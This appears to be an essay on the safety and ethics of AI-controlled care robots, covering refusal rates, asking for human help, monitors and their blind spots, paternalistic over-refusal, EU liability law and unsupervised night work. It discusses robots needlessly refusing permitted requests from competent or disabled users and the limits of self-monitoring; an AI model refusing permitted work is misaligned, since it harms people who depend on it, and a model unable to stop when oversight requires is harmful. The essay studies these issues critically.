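All of these models are now old, and completing a sentence isn't the same as controlling a robot. The best current models refuse flagrantly harmful requests much more reliably. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. The results from RoboBrain suggest that manufacturers who choose a small model to save money or time can't rely on it to refuse as often.

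The newer tests measure harm. They don't check whether a robot treats a blind person worse than a sighted one, so they don't show that the bias has gone. Leaving disabilities out of the robot's instructions would prevent some of it, but a robot that guides a blind resident needs to be told that she can't see its lights. Manufacturers could instead run every test twice, with and without the disability, and look for differences that the person's needs don't explain.

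### Whom to ask, and what to do meanwhile

Ren and colleagues allow a human or "any other supervisor agent" to answer the robot's questions, which leaves open who is fit to answer them. A robot near vulnerable people needs a list of contacts for each kind of question, and a safe action to take if none of them replies.

| Question | Whom to ask | How long it can wait | Meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
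| Which cup? | The user | Minutes | Stays where it is |
| Start the lift? | The user, and a carer who can see her | As long as she is stable on the bed | Keeps its arms clear |
| Continue the lift? | Usually nobody can answer in time | A second or two | Lowers her |
| Hand over more medicine? | Someone responsible for her medicines | Depends on the medicine | Keeps it locked away |

The third row shows the limit of asking for help, since even a prompt remote answer may take ten seconds. The robot should therefore ask while it can still wait safely. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes a monitor called PRISM that could help. It warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, for example because it is holding something or has people around it. The researchers think robots could eventually use PRISM to avoid such situations themselves.

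Now suppose the woman took her evening tablets at eight. At nine she tells the robot that she hasn't had them and asks it to bring them. Her words are clear, so a planner could easily give "bring the tablets" a score of 0.91 and not ask anyone. If the robot does ask whether she is sure, she will say yes, and it will have followed the method and received a sincere but wrong answer.

A request can be dangerous because of something that happened earlier. In one such task from Zhu and colleagues, the user has the robot move a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, then asks the robot to hand them the pan. Remembering its own actions would help the robot here, but not if a woman asks it for tablets that a carer gave her an hour earlier. The robot would have to check the home's medicine record, and even that may be wrong, because a carer's signature doesn't prove that she swallowed the tablets.

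The robot should therefore keep the tablets locked away and ask the nurse or senior carer responsible for medicines that evening. The woman's daughter can report what she saw but shouldn't approve a dose unless she is responsible for the medicines. In a private flat, the robot might contact a pharmacist or an out-of-hours medical service. It can tell the woman, "The record says you had them at eight. I've asked Anna to check." It shouldn't lie for convenience by saying the tablets have run out.

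How long the robot can wait depends on what a missed dose would do. A vitamin can wait until morning. If the tablets are for Parkinson's disease, a long delay may leave her unable to move, so the robot should try a second contact within minutes. If she seems newly drowsy or confused, she may already have had too much, and the robot should call for urgent help at once.

Even an errand that is harmless in itself can contribute to harm. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home where a resident asks a humanoid for water to take with her pills. Refusing water to everyone who mentions pills would be absurd. The robot can bring the water and, if the record shows that no dose is due, tell a carer that the resident may have tablets in her room.

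### When refusal becomes paternalism

The locked tablets protect the woman because she has forgotten something she would want to know. The same refusal would be harder to justify for the retired engineer with brittle bones. Suppose her doctor has prescribed a painkiller to take as needed and she is within the limit, but the robot refuses her another because she is 88 and has already had one today. She can assess the risk at least as well as the robot's planner can.

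A robot's refusal to fetch something is only annoying for a person who can walk to the cupboard. The man with quadriplegia who controls a robot through his forearm muscles has to go without, because he can't fetch anything himself. People who depend most on a robot therefore lose most when it is too cautious. The figures for needless caution in *EmbodiSafety* suggest that such refusals could be common, and a model that treated disabled people as less trustworthy might refuse them more often.

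The argument for refusing is that a wrong refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrong action. Someone who waits 20 minutes for a painkiller suffers, but a double dose of insulin can kill. This argument is strong when the harm would be severe and the user may not understand it, or when the request endangers somebody else, but it is weak when a competent adult asks for a second glass of wine.

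A refusal should cover only the robot's own actions. The robot may decline to hand a resident her tablets, but it shouldn't block the cupboard or hold her wrist, because that is restraint and needs a person's decision. It should also give its reason and offer a quick way to reach someone who can overrule it. Competent users can often overrule the robot themselves, and could decide in advance which risks it should warn them about and which it should leave to them. The home should count refusals by resident, since a robot that keeps refusing one woman may have misunderstood her speech.

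### Confident and wrong

The great advantage of conformal prediction is that it doesn't assume a model's reported confidence is accurate. But it can't correct for something the robot never detected. Ren and colleagues assume that the planner has a correct description of the objects around it. If the cameras miss the blanket, the planner may give lifting a score of 0.91, and the robot will then pull the woman up without asking.

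A second model that checks the first has a similar weakness. In the design by Zhu and colleagues, the planner and the checks use the same camera images and safety rules. The checks can catch a careless plan, but neither they nor the planner can detect a foot hidden under a blanket.

The independent stops and force limits must therefore work whether or not the planner asks for help. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) argues that simple rules, such as halting when someone comes within half a metre, belong in deterministic monitors, which apply the same rule every time. It adds that a language model that can't keep to a numerical distance limit can't be trusted with vaguer safety goals. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly says that the ability of the company's models to stop when a person enters the work area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

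Self-monitoring can't replace review by people either, because requests for help show a supervisor only when the robot was unsure. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 daily movements. If it asked for help before 80 of them, the supervisor would get no request for the other 20. A care home could find some of these by checking a random sample of the lifts the robot did without asking, and by comparing its log with what carers and residents noticed. The review should also cover unexplained bruises, even if the robot never reported being unsure.

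## Should a robot work where nobody can supervise it

Even a robot that is good at asking for help will sometimes act without asking, and at three in the morning nobody may be there to see it. A cautious regulator might conclude that the robot shouldn't be working then at all. The strict argument for this runs as follows:

1. A robot near people can cause serious harm.
2. Exposing people to such harm is acceptable only if a person can step in and prevent it.
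3. Somebody must be answerable for any harm that happens.
4. Some users can't supervise a robot and have nobody who can do it for them.
5. The robot should therefore not act autonomously around those users.

It is hard to deny that a robot strong enough to lift someone can seriously harm them. Some users do have nobody to supervise the robot for them, but often because of someone's decision, such as a care home's choice to roster a single carer at night. The other two premises, about prevention and answerability, are more doubtful.

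### Must a person be able to prevent the harm?

Taken literally, this requirement would rule out many robots even with an attentive carer in the room, because an arm can hit someone before the carer reacts. It would also rule out machines that nearly everyone accepts, such as implanted defibrillators. A defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, sometimes while the patient is asleep. Occasionally it mistakes a harmless rhythm for a dangerous one and delivers a painful, unnecessary shock. Patients accept this because waiting for a person to decide could kill them.

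Lifts are a closer comparison, since they carry anyone who walks in, including toddlers and people with dementia. Many lifts once had an operator, but now nobody supervises the ride. An interlock keeps the car from travelling with its doors open. If the car descends too fast, a mechanical governor triggers clamps that grip the rails. Inspectors check the equipment regularly. New passenger lifts in the EU also need a two-way voice link to a rescue service. The person who answers can't prevent an accident and mainly helps free people from a stopped lift, where they can usually wait safely.

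The premise is more plausible if it requires something reliable to keep the risk low, whether a person or a limit built into the machine. Such limits may be harder to build into a general-purpose robot than into a lift. A lift moves along one path and can hurt people in fairly few ways, most of which depend on things it can measure, such as its speed and whether a door is open. A robot that fetches, washes and lifts meets different hazards with each task, room and body. At the bedside, for example, the hazard could be a trapped foot that its sensors don't detect. A software update can also change how the robot moves from one night to the next, and stopping halfway through lifting someone may itself be dangerous.

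In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) points out that regulators certify aircraft autopilots as closed systems, which are not meant to work under every condition. She asks how anyone could certify an "unbounded system" and leaves the question open. One answer is to certify tasks instead of robots. A robot might have permission to carry water slowly along a corridor without touching anyone, and a separate safety system would restrict it to that task.

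If a robot's arm is too weak to break a wrist, its maker can easily prove that it won't, whatever the controller does. A robot that lifts people can't be that weak, so its maker would need a long record of safe lifts. If each lift has a probability *p* of injuring someone, the probability of *n* lifts in a row without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs enough lifts to bring (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ down to 0.05, which is about 30,000 lifts without an injury. A home that did 120 lifts a night would take 250 nights, with a carer present for every lift. The calculation also assumes that the lifts are alike, so the record would be weak evidence of safety for a resident with an unusual condition, and the maker would probably have to start counting again after a major software update.

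### The nearest person takes the blame

The strict argument suggests that nobody answers for an unsupervised robot. A care home could name someone on the duty roster to answer for it, but this might make matters worse. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

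One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and they misjudged the level. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the most extreme angles, the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped, so it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died, and American headlines focused on the pilots.

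Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the victim, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some of the blame, since police said she had been streaming a television show. But her job was to watch a car that usually needed no help, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

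These are a few famous accidents, so they don't show how often people blame the wrong person. Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Investigators had already spent months studying the causes by the time the public heard about it, and the technicians had had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

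The night carer is in a worse position than the Therac-25 technicians. If the robot pulls the woman over, its log will record that it sent an alert and that the carer took two minutes to arrive. The home and the manufacturer can both cite that log in their defence, although the home chose the staffing and the manufacturer chose a design that needed a faster response. Green's criticism that oversight policies can shield vendors and agencies applies here. Whoever could have changed the outcome should be answerable, and often that isn't the supervisor.

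### Liability without a supervisor's fault

Under European law, a manufacturer can already be held liable when no supervisor was at fault or when there was no supervisor. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) entitles people to compensation for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and Germany's parliament passed its version in October. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, one day earlier than planned before the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Robots already in use stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether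 software counts as a product.

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a robot that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour hurts someone. It also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or machine learning under its control. The manufacturer isn't responsible for the failure of a home's internet connection itself, but a robot that becomes dangerous when the connection drops can be defective.

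A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the specific needs of the group the product is meant for, and foreseeable misuse, such as lapses of concentration or the way children behave. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Both rules count against a dementia-care robot that relies on residents to press stop. But the test is what the public at large may expect, not what one person needs, so it does more to protect the woman from risks related to her dementia than from those related to her sore hip, which nobody recorded.

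She would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That is difficult for someone who may not remember the night, though somebody else can bring the claim on her behalf where the law allows it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
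- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned, for instance by dropping her.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can contest each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. The family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. But the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep the safety software's records for only one year, so the best evidence could be gone by the time the family sues.

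The directive does limit the manufacturer's ability to scapegoat the carer. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation. It can't pay the woman less by arguing that her carer should have come sooner, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the home. Her own fault could reduce the compensation, but a court would probably hesitate to find fault in someone with advanced dementia.

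National law still governs claims against the care home itself, for instance over its staffing, and usually requires proof of fault. The same is probably true of claims over a remote operator's mistake, because the directive covers only those services that are digital and built into or connected with a product. A separate AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive it, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough.

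An insurance payment doesn't heal a broken hip, and it does little to hold anyone accountable. The home should also name the manager who decided that the robot could work at night, and that manager should have to explain the decision to the family. The manager doesn't need to be awake while the robot is working.

### What it costs to refuse

Without the robot, a woman who wakes up needing the toilet must wait for the carer, wet the bed or get up alone on a sore hip. *Granny and the robots*, by Sharkey and Sharkey, quotes a woman who found her husband almost in tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, because staff would have changed the sheets. The paper suggests that a robot wheelchair he could summon himself might prevent such scenes, and that some people might prefer a machine for help with the toilet or a bath.

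The strict argument leaves out the injuries a robot prevents. Suppose the woman gets up alone one night in ten and falls one time in 50 when she does, which averages one fall every 500 nights. A robot that stopped her getting up alone, and injured her about as badly once in 5,000 nights, would make her ten times safer even with nobody watching it. If it injured her once in 50 nights, she would be far better off without it. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no real ones for care robots. Using the robot should probably have to be much safer than going without it, because the home would be imposing a new risk on someone who may be unable to consent to it.

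Refusing to let robots work unsupervised can also harm carers, since lifting people is hard on the back. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research that associates robots with fewer injuries at work, though particularly in manufacturing. In care, an ordinary hoist already takes the weight while a carer stands beside it. The strain on carers' backs is a good reason to buy lifting machines, but it does little to justify letting the machines work unsupervised.

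The loss of independence is a better objection to the strict argument. The man with quadriplegia who steers a robot with faint signals from his forearms can use it to drink without help. If the law required a second person in the room, he would need a helper there whenever he used the robot to drink.

Disability rights support letting a robot work for someone who can't supervise it. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises an equal right to live in the community and requires states to facilitate access to good mobility aids and assistive technology. People without disabilities are generally free to leave machines running while they sleep. A ban based on a user's inability to supervise would most harm people who can't do basic tasks such as fetching water. The argument is weaker for users who can't decide in advance which risks to take, even with support, although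 they have the same claim to help. The convention also lists personal assistance among the services that disabled people should have access to, so a government can't meet its obligations by providing only a robot.

### An excuse for leaving people alone

Sharkey and Sharkey worry that robots will become an excuse for neglect. They imagine relatives saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she’s got the robot to talk to". They also fear that being lifted and fed by machines will make people feel like objects. *In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) goes further and predicts that, under economic pressure, care robots would most likely reduce human contact. It objects even to robots that clean floors, because a human cleaner may be one of the few people who stop to chat.

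Care services have a motive to do what the Sparrows predict. SHERPA's *Dignity, Robots and Care for the Elderly* describes a sector that struggles to recruit and keep workers and relies heavily on unpaid carers, mostly women. Japan already allows some homes to schedule fewer night staff if they install monitoring devices, so it is plausible that technology will take the place of people at night. The shortage of workers also counts against a ban, because much of the work robots didn't do would fall to wives and daughters.

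Residents who see only machines lose human company, which matters whether or not it affects their memory. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. The study doesn't show that loneliness caused the disease, because early disease may have made some of them withdraw. The evidence that robots can replace human company is weak. In one experiment, a robot dog reduced loneliness in care homes about as much as a real dog did, but the comparison group had no visits at all. The director of a Japanese home said that residents liked a talking robot for about a month, but that "stuffed animals are more popular". After that month, the robot spent most of two years in a corner.

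Better supervision would do nothing about this, because a remote operator could watch a robot perfectly while nobody visited the woman for a week. Safety law doesn't help much either. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Machinery Regulation deals only with safety. Sharkey and Sharkey reject a blanket ban and propose guidelines, ideally backed by law, that would limit how long a person can be left alone with a robot and require the robot to ask before moving anyone. A home could also measure how much time each resident spends with people before and after the robot arrives. If that time falls, the home should have to change its staffing, even if the robot has never hurt anybody.

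### Three policies for the night shift

A regulator could require a supervisor in the room, allow only tasks with proven limits, or allow more tasks if a remote supervisor guarantees a response time. The woman's night would go differently under each policy:

| Policy | What the robot does when she sits up | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor present | Calls the carer and keeps its arms clear until she comes | The woman gets up alone while she waits |
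| Proven limits only | Turns on a dim light, speaks to her and calls the carer, but never touches her | She stands up because of the voice and trips on the blanket |
| Remote supervisor | Also lets an operator look and talk to her, and steadies her if the operator approves | The operator can't see the blanket, or answers too late |

Requiring a carer to supervise in the room is the safest policy for the lift itself, because the carer can pull back the blanket and ask the woman what she wants. It also guarantees that the woman sees a person. But the carer may have to leave another resident half changed, and a short-staffed home might be tempted to count the carer as present when she is upstairs.

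Even if robots are allowed only tasks with proven limits, simple prompts can achieve a good deal. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a flat that engineers fitted out for a man with dementia. When he left his bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested that he go there. If he went to the front door, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he went out anyway, the system alerted staff. He slept better and was incontinent less often. However, he was only one man, and the engineers had studied his habits closely and consulted his daughter and care workers. Even a prompt therefore needs testing with the person who will hear it.

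A remote supervisor lets the robot do more, but not as much more as a guaranteed response time suggests. Suppose the company promises to answer 98% of calls within three seconds. If the robot calls four times a night, about one answer will be late every 12 nights. The robot must therefore be able to wait safely before it makes any call, and the guarantee must also cover how soon somebody can reach the bed. An operator with 20 robots and a few seconds to judge a dark bedroom could easily become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over.

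For the care home, the best rule seems to be that when no carer is in the room, the robot does only tasks with proven limits and doesn't take anyone's weight. A remote nurse could talk to the woman until a carer arrives. The robot could later be allowed to steady her without a carer, if enough nights with one present show that it is safe.

Requiring a supervisor in the room would effectively ban robots from the homes of people who live alone. The man with quadriplegia should be free to use his robot at home unsupervised, within force limits that nobody can switch off remotely, because he understands what might go wrong and can decide that the independence is worth the risk. A woman with advanced dementia who lives alone can't make that decision. If she regularly needs lifting at night, she needs a person to come, and a more capable robot shouldn't be a reason to stop sending someone.
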